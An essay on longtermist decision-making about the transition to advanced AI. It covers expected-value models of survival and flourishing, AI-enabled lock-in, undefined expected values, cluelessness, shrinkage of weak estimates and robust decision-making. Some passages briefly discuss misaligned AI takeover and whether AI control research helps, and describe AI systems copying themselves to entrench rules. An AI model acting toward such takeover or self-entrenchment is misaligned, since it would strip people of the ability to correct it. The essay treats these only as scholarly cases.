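The paper's main example is called Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would reduce it to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 1, then Kb = 1, Kx = 0.95, Pb = 0.99 and Px = 1:

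- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it makes catastrophe less likely, even though it lowers expected value. It would raise expected value only if the risk of catastrophe without it were above 5 percent.

The example compares one century of risk with a permanent loss of quality. If terrorists posed the same 1 percent risk every century, the total would pass 5 percent in the sixth, and the world government would be the better choice. MacAskill expects the danger to fade sooner. Replying to a similar worry under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he quoted Shulman's argument that cheap detection of pathogens, settlements in space and well-aligned AI would probably bring the risk of extinction close to zero within a few centuries. In that case,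 the best answer to the terrorists may be a temporary government, which would avoid most of the 5 percent loss, though it would be difficult to make sure the government was temporary.

### Why institutions might matter for so long

A trajectory impact is large only if it lasts. Forethought's paper argues that advanced AI could make lock-in possible for the first time, which would answer a sceptic who said that all dictatorships and constitutions eventually end and only extinction is permanent. Human officials die and their successors change their minds, but an AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Settling space might have a similar effect. The distances between stars favour defenders, so whoever first claims a star system might keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think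 lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

Temporary institutions can still determine what becomes permanent. The paper gives the example of a dictator who can hold power for only ten years but uses them to secure another twenty, during which advanced AI arrives and makes his rule permanent. The authors therefore want to delay some commitments and improve others. Treaties on digital minds or space could expire unless governments renewed them, and no single country or company should dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI. Bostrom's launch model gave the same score to any two societies that made their AI safe equally fast, but their scores could be far apart if the calculation includes the quality of the future.

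*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that present choices could have very long-lasting effects but doubts that anyone can tell which will be good. For instance, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent advisers could have drafted later. Forethought's supplement concedes that early action is more likely to prove irrelevant or have unpredictable effects, but argues that the work can still have a high expected value after a 90 percent reduction for these problems. Such a reduction is fair if the effects are merely uncertain, but it doesn't help if people are as likely to do harm as good, because the expected effect is then zero however large the stakes.

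### The worlds that need saving

The quality of a society's preparation also affects how much its survival is worth. In an example from the supplement, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19 percent. The badly run world has a 38 percent risk and Flourishing of 1 percent. On average, the risk is 20 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent.

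Suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world she saved was the badly run one is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95 percent. Its expected Flourishing is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9 percent, so saving it was worth about a fifth of what it would have been worth at the 10 percent average.

On the same figures, the well-run world has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.19, or about 0.186, and the badly run world has one of 0.62 × 0.01, or 0.0062. Turning the badly run world into the well-run one would multiply its expected value by about 30, while removing all its risk of catastrophe but leaving it badly run would raise its expected value only to 0.01.

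All this assumes that danger and bad government go together. A commenter on the launch post argued that competition between scientists, companies and countries drives much of the danger from AI but has also driven much of human progress. A world under one all-powerful ruler might be safer but worse. If we swap the two levels of Flourishing in the example, so that the dangerous world is the better one, the expected Flourishing of a world that someone saves rises to 18.1 percent, and saving it is worth almost twice what we would estimate from the average.

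MacAskill replied that competition may not have such good effects after advanced AI. Free societies have done well partly because they were better at science and economic growth, and he does not expect these advantages to set societies apart in future. He also argued that a competent world would probably have prevented the catastrophe anyway, so a world in which one person's effort made the difference is probably in poor shape. This second argument is stronger, though an alert citizen or a good safety researcher could also make the difference in a well-run world. MacAskill called the point "a bit of a throwaway argument", but it seems more important than that, because even its direction depends on what kind of society produces the risk.

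### What the percentages assume

The figures for Flourishing are MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgements, not measurements, and they depend on a particular way of measuring value. Saying that a future has 10 percent of the value of the best one requires a zero point, here extinction, and a scale on which differences in value have definite sizes. The gambles provide that scale only for someone who can rank every pair of prospects. The authors call this a very substantive assumption, and anyone who thinks some values are incommensurable will reject it.

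Low percentages can also mislead. Moorhouse warned in the discussion thread that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value may sound barren, but it could be far better than any society that has ever existed, and its inhabitants' joy and freedom would be real.

The choice of moral theory can change the percentages by a factor of thousands. If value grows in proportion to resources, a wonderful civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a fairly low upper limit, a common-sense utopia might achieve 80 percent of the possible value. Flourishing could then be high, and the case for concentrating on Survival would be much stronger.

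MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that few bounded theories make a near-best future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can add so little that each extra resource is worth almost as much as the last, and the theory behaves like an unbounded one. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and the theory counts good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of suffering could cancel half the value of a future with 10²² good star systems. The remaining theories, which subtract bad from good before applying the limit, are more forgiving, but under them a tiny change in the balance of good and bad can take a vast future from no better than extinction to near-best.

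Someone unsure which theory is right has to compare them, and the method of comparison can decide the answer. The authors imagine two plans:

| Plan | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Bold | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They divide their confidence equally between an unbounded theory, one with only an upper limit and one with limits in both directions. If they assume that the best feasible future is better than extinction by the same amount under all three, the cautious plan is easily the better one, and the bold plan is far worse than extinction. If they instead match the theories in pairs, using judgements on which each pair seems to agree, the bold plan looks much better, even though the probabilities haven't changed. The authors call such comparisons "very thorny" and avoid firm conclusions, although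 they think the most plausible methods give unbounded theories more influence over choices between good futures.

MacAskill has since proposed a theory that places a limit on value, in *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. As he explains in *The Saturation View some responses*, near-duplicates of existing lives or experiences add less and less value, with the total tending towards a bound. On an unbounded theory of the kind that *No Easy Eutopia* favours, the best future would repeat the most valuable arrangement of matter as often as possible. On the new view, most of those copies would add almost nothing. The same civilisation could therefore score very differently under the two theories. This is a good reason to follow MacAskill's advice and aim for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could still reach a near-best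 future, instead of any particular utopia.

### Can anyone improve it?

How much one more person can do about a problem depends on how neglected it is as well as how large it is. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is a problem about 100 times as large as Survival, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. They argue that people badly want to stay alive and will spend heavily once they see a danger. Based on the US government's figure for the value of a life, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Nobody has a comparable interest in whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake.

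The supplement estimates that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Survival, meaning that a given effort would bring that much less progress. A company can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research by itself, but rights for digital minds need legislation, and many people may oppose them out of self-interest. Multiplying the three estimates would make work on Flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on Survival. The authors conclude only that the two are at least roughly comparable, and MacAskill says he is not confident that Flourishing deserves higher priority. The authors seem right not to take the multiplication literally.

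Their best evidence that progress is possible is the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, they recall, the field had almost no organisations to work for or donate to, and they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Research and new organisations changed that. They suggest starting in the same way with present-day versions of distant problems, such as rules for asteroid mining, which could set precedents for dividing up more distant resources. But they wrote in August 2025 that such work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, and the rapid progress METR has reported since then makes that harder to count on.

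### The route as well as the destination

*Better Futures* leaves open whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. In the 2026 discussion, a reader, Rafael, questioned its comparison of a near-best future to an island humanity is trying to reach by ship. Since the ship will probably miss the island, he asked, why not concentrate on improving the ship and finding better waters? Moorhouse agreed that a society's value might depend on the path it had taken. He hoped that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements would usually call for similar policies, and said that concentration of power, for example, looks bad for both. The product model gives some reason to doubt this, since a single ruler could raise the chance of getting every factor right at once.

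An expected-value calculation can include the route to an outcome if it assigns values to whole histories instead of final states. A world government that won a free vote could then score higher than an identical one that seized power. This would not satisfy people who think some routes are wrong however good the resulting history is. Moorhouse's position is compatible with their view, because he does not claim that the plan with the highest expected value is always the right one.

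## When the expected value is undefined or unknown

Bostrom's launch date and MacAskill's product of Survival and Flourishing both depend on averages over possible futures. They can guide policy only if those averages exist and someone can estimate them well enough to compare policies. Some philosophers doubt that the averages exist once the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. Others think nobody knows enough to say whether a given act raises or lowers them. Better evidence could help with the second problem but not the first.

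### A sum with no total

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson starts from three claims that many of his colleagues accept:

- Impartiality: the value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it.
- Additivity: one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the lives in it is at least as great.
- Expected value theory: the best of several risky options is the one with the highest expected value.

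They run into trouble with the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. The possible values are therefore 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

EV = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

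In this order the running total settles at about 0.69, but the game doesn't require this order, and other orders give different totals. Taking two gains for every loss (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on) gives about 1.04, and taking one gain for every four losses gives 0. Because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, a suitable order can produce any total. The game therefore has no expected value, although every payoff is finite. Anyone who compares options only by expected value cannot rank the game above or below anything else, or even say that it is as good as itself.

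Smooth distributions can have the same defect. The Agnesi game can produce any value v, with probability density

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²))

This is a Cauchy distribution, a symmetrical hump centred on zero whose tails thin out slowly. The positive values up to a limit V contribute ln(1 + V²)/(2π) to the expected value. This is about 2.2 when V is a thousand and 4.4 when V is a million, and it grows without limit as V increases. The negative values down to −V contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Counting gains and losses up to the same limit therefore gives zero, but counting gains up to 2V and losses only down to −V gives about 0.22 for any large V.

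### Why the far future might resemble such a game

Somebody might play the Pasadena game one day, and any non-zero probability of this would make the expected value of the whole future undefined. But a person might reasonably claim to know that nobody ever will, so Wilkinson relies instead on a model of life after some distant time, when we can infer almost nothing about particular events from present evidence.

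In the model, life spreads into separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant clusters eventually move apart too fast to affect each other, and a disaster in one leaves the others unharmed. In each period, every cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding a new one. The total value of the future is proportional to the sum of the clusters' lifespans in years, multiplied by the average value of a year in one cluster, which may be positive or negative.

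Suppose, for illustration, that each cluster has a one in a million chance per year of dying out and the same chance of founding another. Starting from one cluster, the expected number is then one in every future year. The chance that any life remains is one half after a million years and about one in a thousand after a billion, but if life does last a billion years, there will be about a thousand clusters on average. Each year therefore adds one expected cluster-year, so the expected total over endless time is infinite, even though life is certain to die out eventually. If an average year may be good or bad, the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, as in the Agnesi game. Wilkinson simplifies the resulting distribution into what he calls the Aquila game, whose density is a/(b + |v|√|v|) for positive constants a and b. Its tails are even thicker than those of the Agnesi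 game.

He considers several doubts about the model. Civilisation may be unable to keep growing forever, or one physical event could destroy every cluster at once. He answers that we do not know whether either is true, and that any non-zero probability that the model is correct leaves the overall expected value undefined. Another doubt is that future people will probably be better at making lives good than at making them bad. This changes the shape of the distribution, but the losses remain infinite unless their probability is exactly zero.

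The argument therefore depends on never rounding a very small probability down to zero. If someone was certain that life can use only finite resources for a finite time, their expected value would be defined again. Physics may support that view, but it seems bold to claim certainty about the next trillion years.

Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism* made an earlier version of this complaint that was easier to answer. It argued that expected values over the future are undefined, partly because the set of possible futures is infinite. A commenter replied that the set is infinite for next week too, since a housemate might shout any whole number in the next minute, yet a host can still estimate how many guests will come to a party. That reply does not work against Wilkinson. His difficulty comes from how slowly the probabilities shrink as the values grow, and they do not shrink that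 slowly for the number of guests at a party.

Bostrom's launch model avoids the problem because it counts only people now alive, whose expected remaining life is finite. MacAskill's Flourishing might not avoid it, because it is an average that includes futures even better than the 99.99th percentile, where he sets the best feasible future. On Wilkinson's model, those futures are enough to leave the average undefined.

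### What each way out costs

If the three claims are all true and the model has any nonzero probability, saving a child's life is no better than doing nothing. Wilkinson considers that absurd, so at least one of these assumptions must be false.

Putting a limit on value, as MacAskill's saturation view does, would keep the expected value defined, because numbers that all lie between two bounds always have an average. But this gives up Additivity, since even a vast number of extra good lives would add almost nothing once value was near the limit. Giving less weight to later lives would sacrifice Impartiality and might not work. As a commenter on Masrani's post pointed out, anyone who gives some credence to fast enough growth can still end up with an undefined sum.

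Another possibility is to keep the totals but change the attitude to risk, so that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If a decision-maker uses the cube root of value, 1,000 units count as 10 and a million count as 100. The Aquila game then has an expected utility of zero, and its variants become comparable. (A square root, the example in the paper, is slightly too weak for tails this thick.) But this approach makes the decision-maker risk-seeking about losses. On the cube-root scale, a certain loss of 1,000 is worse than an even chance of losing 2,500 or nothing, which is a strange principle for a government deciding how to handle a dangerous technology. Wilkinson adds that people normally settle their attitude to risk by thinking about simple cases, and it seems backwards to choose one because it makes the sums converge.

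He prefers to extend expected value theory. Line up the outcomes of each option from worst to best. Subtract one option's value from the other's at each position, so that the median is compared with the median and the 90th percentile with the 90th. Leave out an equal share at each end, say the bottom and top 1 percent, and average the differences that remain. Then let the share shrink towards zero. In symbols, if v_A(P) is the value that lies a fraction P of the way along option A's outcomes,

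IV*(A, B) = lim (ε→0) ∫ [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP, taken from P = ε to P = 1 − ε

Option A is better if the result is positive. Wilkinson calls this Invariant Value Theory*. It matches ordinary expected value wherever that exists. Saving a child adds the same amount at every position, so under this theory it is better than doing nothing by exactly that amount.

The rule also, awkwardly, violates Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, replacing a chance of B in a gamble with an equal chance of A makes the gamble better. Trimming both ends equally may also seem arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming gives every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre, which seems a good reason if one already accepts risk neutrality.

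More disturbingly, if the long-run future leans towards good, the rule ranks any increase in the probability of reaching it, however slight, above any finite benefit to people now alive. A government that followed the rule would withhold a cure for cancer for a one in a trillion improvement in humanity's long-run prospects. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication, and he allows that his rule may fail altogether under more complicated models of the future. The rule makes it possible to rank policies again, but the ranking depends almost entirely on the part of the future that people know least about, and they still have to find out which policy makes reaching that future more likely.

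### Reasons on both sides

Even trivial acts have effects that nobody can foresee. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines pausing on the way home to help an old woman across the road. The pause changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows from the decision to stop.

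These effects need not fade over time, because there is no reason why the number of lives affected should fall from one generation to the next. We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the woman will turn out better than walking past.

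Greaves thinks this does no harm to our decisions. We have no more reason to expect the better child from stopping than from walking on, so the two possibilities deserve equal probability and contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. The philosopher James Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, which can give contradictory answers. For example, if we know only that a book is about to come off a shelf, we might say the probability that it is red is one half, because it is either red or not, or one tenth, if we count ten possible colours. The objection seems weak in the road example, where the two possibilities mirror each other exactly, and Greaves considers this kind of reasoning much less problematic than Lenman did.

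She is troubled instead by a situation she calls complex cluelessness. In this situation, there are definite reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would be better, definite reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a rule requiring outside testing of powerful AI systems might catch dangerous flaws and slow down careless companies, but it might also give the public false confidence or push the work into military projects that are exempt. These considerations are not symmetrical, so nobody can simply give them equal weight.

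### A range from −2 to +2

Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent this state of mind. Suppose the testing rule makes the world 10 units better with probability p and 10 units worse otherwise, compared with having no rule. The evidence supports any figure for p between 0.4 and 0.6. Then

EV = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

and the expected value lies anywhere between −2 and +2. If one option counts as better only when it has the higher expected value at every admissible p, then neither the rule nor its absence is better.

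As with incommensurable values, a small added benefit may not settle the choice, though it would break an exact tie. If the testing rule brought a guaranteed benefit of one unit, its expected value would range from −1 to +3, which still includes zero. The guaranteed benefit would have to exceed two units to make the whole range positive.

A government that is clueless about whether to have tests at all may still be able to choose between two versions of the rule. Suppose a revised version gains 11 units or loses 9, with the same unknown p. At every value of p, its expected value is exactly one unit higher than the original's. The two ranges overlap, since the revised version's runs from −1 to +3 and the original's from −2 to +2, so someone who looked only at the ranges would wrongly conclude that the versions cannot be ranked.

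Requiring an option to win at every p means that a single extreme value can block a verdict. If the evidence allowed any p from 0.49 to 0.6, the expected value would range from −0.2 to +2. Most people would consider that a fairly good case for testing, but the strict rule would support testing no more than it did before. Using the midpoint of the range would give a verdict, but it would depend on exactly where the range ends, which evidence this poor seldom establishes.

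A person with unranked options may also lose by trading. Suppose she has the testing rule with its extra unit. She may swap that for having no rule, since neither is better, and then swap again for the testing rule without the extra unit. She is back to the same rule but has one unit less. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that this argument assumes people should judge each choice only by what lies ahead of them. Someone who remembers what she gave up can decline the second swap. This avoids the loss, but it means that what she should do now can depend on offers that are no longer available.

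### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Using the range for p assumes that we can list the possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, in all places and times, don't have such a list. They think in coarse categories and haven't thought of some possibilities, a condition he calls unawareness.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, explains how to compare strategies when their expected values are undefined or unknown. The category "misaligned AI takes over" includes both a future in which AI converts everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves people 1 percent of the resources of space. Suppose these are worth 0 and 50 units. One reasonable person might weight them 0.8 and 0.2 and another 0.2 and 0.8, so the category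 is worth anything from 10 to 40. The value of a catch-all category for possibilities nobody has imagined is even vaguer. DiGiovanni calculates each strategy's expected value under every admissible set of weights, and counts one strategy as better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. In his illustration, the research could change the probability that AI takes over and permanently imposes its values by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The probability might rise if developers who had control measures in place became complacent. The research could also change the probability that fairly benevolent humans end up in charge by between −0.5 and +1 percentage points. He says that he made the figures up, and that this is the point,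 because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. With ranges like these, the research comes out positive under some weights and negative under others.

It may also be unclear whether the research has the right target. DiGiovanni does not think we can assume, as most people would, that space settled by humans is better than space settled by misaligned AI, because both categories are so broad. He quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who take the opposite view. They do not believe any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. They and DiGiovanni disagree about how wide the ranges of probabilities should be. His method cannot settle this, because it fails to give a verdict only if one starts with wide ranges.

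In 2026 DiGiovanni restated the argument in three steps. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that adding up all the consequences would show that the first had the higher expected value. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason. DiGiovanni says it is too coarse for any two acts. The implications would be severe, but few people had responded in public, so the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, invited rebuttals. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an entry strong enough to change the debate. The contest drew 76 essays, and the judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not award the larger prize.

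Some critics say that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new danger should change our view of what else we may have missed, which would break the symmetry. This is unconvincing by itself, since someone can treat the unknown as neutral now and revise that view after a discovery. His better reply, in a 2025 essay, is that people do not discover possibilities at random. They notice those that interest them or that make their favourite projects look good, so the possibilities they have missed may differ systematically from those they know.

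Another critic, Arepo, argued in the comments on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement that precise estimates have worked well for short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions are not different in principle. DiGiovanni's work suggests that they differ in two ways. People making ordinary decisions usually understand the mechanisms or have succeeded in similar cases, whereas new considerations have reversed earlier conclusions about how to improve the whole future. How far a good forecasting record carries over to an unprecedented transition is an empirical question.

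DiGiovanni points out that the argument applies only to impartial reasoning about total consequences, so someone who accepts it can still act on reasons such as honesty and compassion. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, tries to save part of the impartial reasoning as well, by setting aside the consequences about which we are clueless and deciding on the basis of the others. A government might then adopt a safety test because it protects present users, without claiming to know its effects in a million years. It is hard to decide which consequences to set aside, however. Sorting them by person can give a different answer from sorting them by region of space and time, and the resulting preferences may be cyclic.

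### Distrusting large, weak estimates

Other sceptics accept that people should estimate expected values but object to taking the estimates at face value. The fullest statement of this objection is *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell by its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Three reviews are weak evidence, so a sensible diner assumes the first restaurant is closer to average than its rating suggests.

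The same adjustment works for estimates of how much good an act will do. Start with a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, then

adjusted value = (prior/σ₀² + estimate/σ₁²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²)

Suppose acts of a certain kind usually have a value of 0 ± 1, and someone estimates that a new one is worth 100 ± 50. The adjusted value is (100/2,500)/(1 + 1/2,500), or about 0.04. An estimate of 10 ± 1 would be adjusted to 5, about 125 times as much, because it is much better supported.

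GiveWell applies this adjustment to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic unless he is given a few dollars. On a naive calculation, a large enough threat outweighs any doubt that he can carry it out. But if the claimed value is X and the error is as large as the claim, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This equals 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100, so more extravagant threats get less weight.

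The result is only as reliable as the prior. With a prior of 0 ± 50 instead of 0 ± 1, the estimate of 100 ± 50 shrinks to 50 instead of 0.04. It is hard to say which prior suits a policy on advanced AI. One based on ordinary legislation would lead us to dismiss almost any claim of enormous effects, including true ones. GiveWell admits that people can rarely justify a prior formally, and that different priors can cause major disagreements.

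The prior's bell shape also matters, because it makes a value 100 standard deviations from the mean practically impossible. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) works through an example using priors with much fatter tails, but he has to switch from means to medians because the means come out unrealistically high. A median can exist even when an expected value does not. Shrinkage therefore helps with poor estimates, but it does not solve Wilkinson's problem.

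Karnofsky adds a useful test for any solution. He would like to be willing to pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but still refuse to pay the mugger. Distrusting poorly supported estimates distinguishes the two offers, while putting a limit on value does not, since it makes both less attractive when N is huge.

### One model or several perspectives

Formal adjustments of this kind are rarely practical, so Karnofsky also describes a less formal approach. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways to make a decision. Sequence thinking means putting every consideration into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which option each supports, and limiting the influence of very uncertain perspectives.

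The post compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar and then discounts for doubts. He halves the vaccine estimate twice, to a quarter of its original value. He cuts the space colonisation estimate by 95 percent for speculation, 75 percent for doubts about the organisation, 80 percent because experts prefer the other charity and 95 percent for track record, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines, and estimates of the value of space colonisation are easily that large. A cluster thinker counts the same estimate as one uncertain point for the space charity, and chooses the vaccines because the better-supported considerations favour them.

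Cluster thinking protects against errors in a long argument, where a single missing factor can make the result thousands of times too high or too low. It also makes an obvious harm now harder to justify by a speculative benefit later. GiveWell compares someone making a strange and momentous choice to a drunk who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height. The drunk should not try to find the flaw in the argument, because he would be looking for it with the same impaired judgement.

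The same caution can make people ignore things that matter. In the comments, Robert Wiblin imagined that scientists discover the universe to be 10²² times larger than they thought. Someone who had already given the space charity the highest score for potential would not change their choice. Nick Beckstead worried about a plan with several minor advantages and an uncertain but serious chance of causing a nuclear meltdown, a risk that should decide the matter. Karnofsky recommends sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice.

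He also points out that successful forecasters combine several models and do not let any one of them dominate. This is good evidence for combining forecasts, but it does not show that perspectives should vote on what to do. Suppose three advisers consider whether to launch an AI system, which would gain 5 units if all went well and lose 100 in a catastrophe. (The figures are invented.)

| Adviser | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of launching | Vote |
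|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.95 | Launch |
| B | 2% | 2.9 | Launch |
| C | 30% | −26.5 | Wait |
| Average forecast | 11% | −6.55 | Wait |

The vote is two to one for launching, while the average of the forecasts gives a strong reason to wait. A vote ignores how much each adviser thinks is at stake. Giving better-supported opinions more votes, as Karnofsky would, might correct this, but the success of combined forecasts doesn't tell us how many more to give. If we average the forecasts instead, and C had said that a catastrophe would mean a loss of a trillion units, C's opinion would again dominate the calculation, which cluster thinking is supposed to prevent.

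### Policies that hold up in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed robust decision-making, a more systematic method for long-term policy. Analysts begin with several candidate policies and use computer models to test each one in very many scenarios. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails badly, revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well across the scenarios, even if it is the best in few of them.

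One way to measure this is regret, the difference between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Suppose a government can introduce a new AI system quickly or in stages:

| | Technology is safe | Technology is unreliable | Technology is dangerous | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
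| Fast policy | 100 | 40 | 0 | 84 | 30 |
| Staged policy | 80 | 60 | 30 | 73 | 20 |

The fast policy has the higher expected value, but its regret is 0 if the technology is safe, 20 if it is unreliable and 30 if it is dangerous. The staged policy has a regret of 20 in the first case and 0 in the other two. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will therefore choose the staged policy.

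Neither answer is obviously right, but the table shows what the government needs to find out. If the two bad scenarios are equally likely, the staged policy has the higher expected value whenever the probability that the technology is safe is below 5/9, or about 56 percent. The government therefore needs to judge only whether the evidence puts that probability above 56 percent, which is much easier than deciding whether it is 0.7 or 0.8. If it is above 56 percent, the case for the staged policy depends on caution alone.

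The staged policy also looks better if officials can learn from the early stages. Suppose they speed up once they see that the technology is safe, and so achieve 95 instead of 80 in that scenario. The policy's expected value then rises to 85, just above that of the fast policy, and its largest regret falls to 5. Lempert and his colleagues favour adaptive policies for this reason. A whole society can also aim to keep its options open.

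Minimising the largest regret can, however, make the choice between two policies depend on a third that would be rejected anyway. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a reckless policy that would score 120 if the technology is safe, 0 if it is unreliable and −200 if it is dangerous. It has a lower expected value than the fast policy and a far larger maximum regret than either the fast or the staged policy, so nobody using these rules would choose it. But it raises the best possible score in the safe scenario to 120, which increases the staged policy's largest regret to 40 and leaves the fast policy's at 30. The government would therefore switch from the staged policy to the fast one.

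The result also depends heavily on which scenarios analysts include. If they drop the dangerous one, the largest regret is 20 for both policies, and the rule doesn't favor either. If they keep it, it counts as much at a probability of one in a billion as at 10 percent. So a method that avoids explicit probabilities still gives weight to some scenarios and none to others. DiGiovanni would add that the most important scenario may be one nobody has thought of.

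Defenders of expected value make a similar point about anyone who declines to calculate. A government that puts off a decision on AI has in effect chosen delay, and delay maximises expected value only under certain assumptions. Assuming the bad scenarios are equally likely, the staged policy in the example maximises expected value only if the technology is less than 56 percent likely to be safe. Officials who believe it is 80 percent likely to be safe should be able to explain why they are choosing the staged policy anyway.

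In reply to a related argument, DiGiovanni says that having to choose does not give anyone an impartial reason to prefer one option. He is right that we cannot infer a person's beliefs from a single decision. She may have chosen the staged policy because she had promised it to voters, or because she gives extra weight to the worst case. The implied probability is still worth working out, because she can then see how much those other reasons have to justify.

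## Plural values and consent: what may not fit in a sum

Two groups of critics would refuse to judge the transition by a single total even if forecasters could supply the probabilities that the sceptics say are missing, and a government knew exactly how likely each policy was to lead to each future. Pluralists hold that the good things in a future differ too much in kind to add up. Defenders of consent hold that even a correct total gives nobody the authority to gamble with other people's lives. The arguments are independent, since someone who thinks happiness is the only good can still insist that people have a right to be asked.

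### Two transitions with certain results

Two hypothetical transitions have certain results. In the prosperous one, AI systems run the economy and the state, and everyone gains 20 years of healthy life, but citizens have nothing important to decide. In the self-governing one, citizens keep control of their laws and adopt AI more slowly, and everyone gains 10 healthy years. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that there are many ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, that they conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. A follower of Berlin might say that neither transition is better overall.

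Having several values does not by itself prevent a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that an act promoting equality and an act promoting liberty are easy to rank by how much they do for liberty. Judging which is better overall is harder, because someone has to decide how much each value matters. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother. Fighting might be better by a precise amount in terms of honour, and staying by a precise amount in terms of love, but it doesn't follow that honour is more or less important than love by any precise amount.

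The case also suggests a limit on the pluralist's argument. Nebel proposes that two options can be related in this way only if each is better than the other in some respect. So a ruler who made people both sicker and less free could not defend himself by saying that values are plural.

### The small-improvement argument

Pluralists need to show that the two transitions are not simply equal in value. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued for a similar conclusion about a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two transitions, it goes as follows:

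1. The prosperous transition is neither better nor worse overall than the self-governing one.
2. One more month of healthy life would make the prosperous transition better than it was.
3. The improved prosperous transition would still not be better than the self-governing one.
4. Therefore the two original transitions are not equally good.

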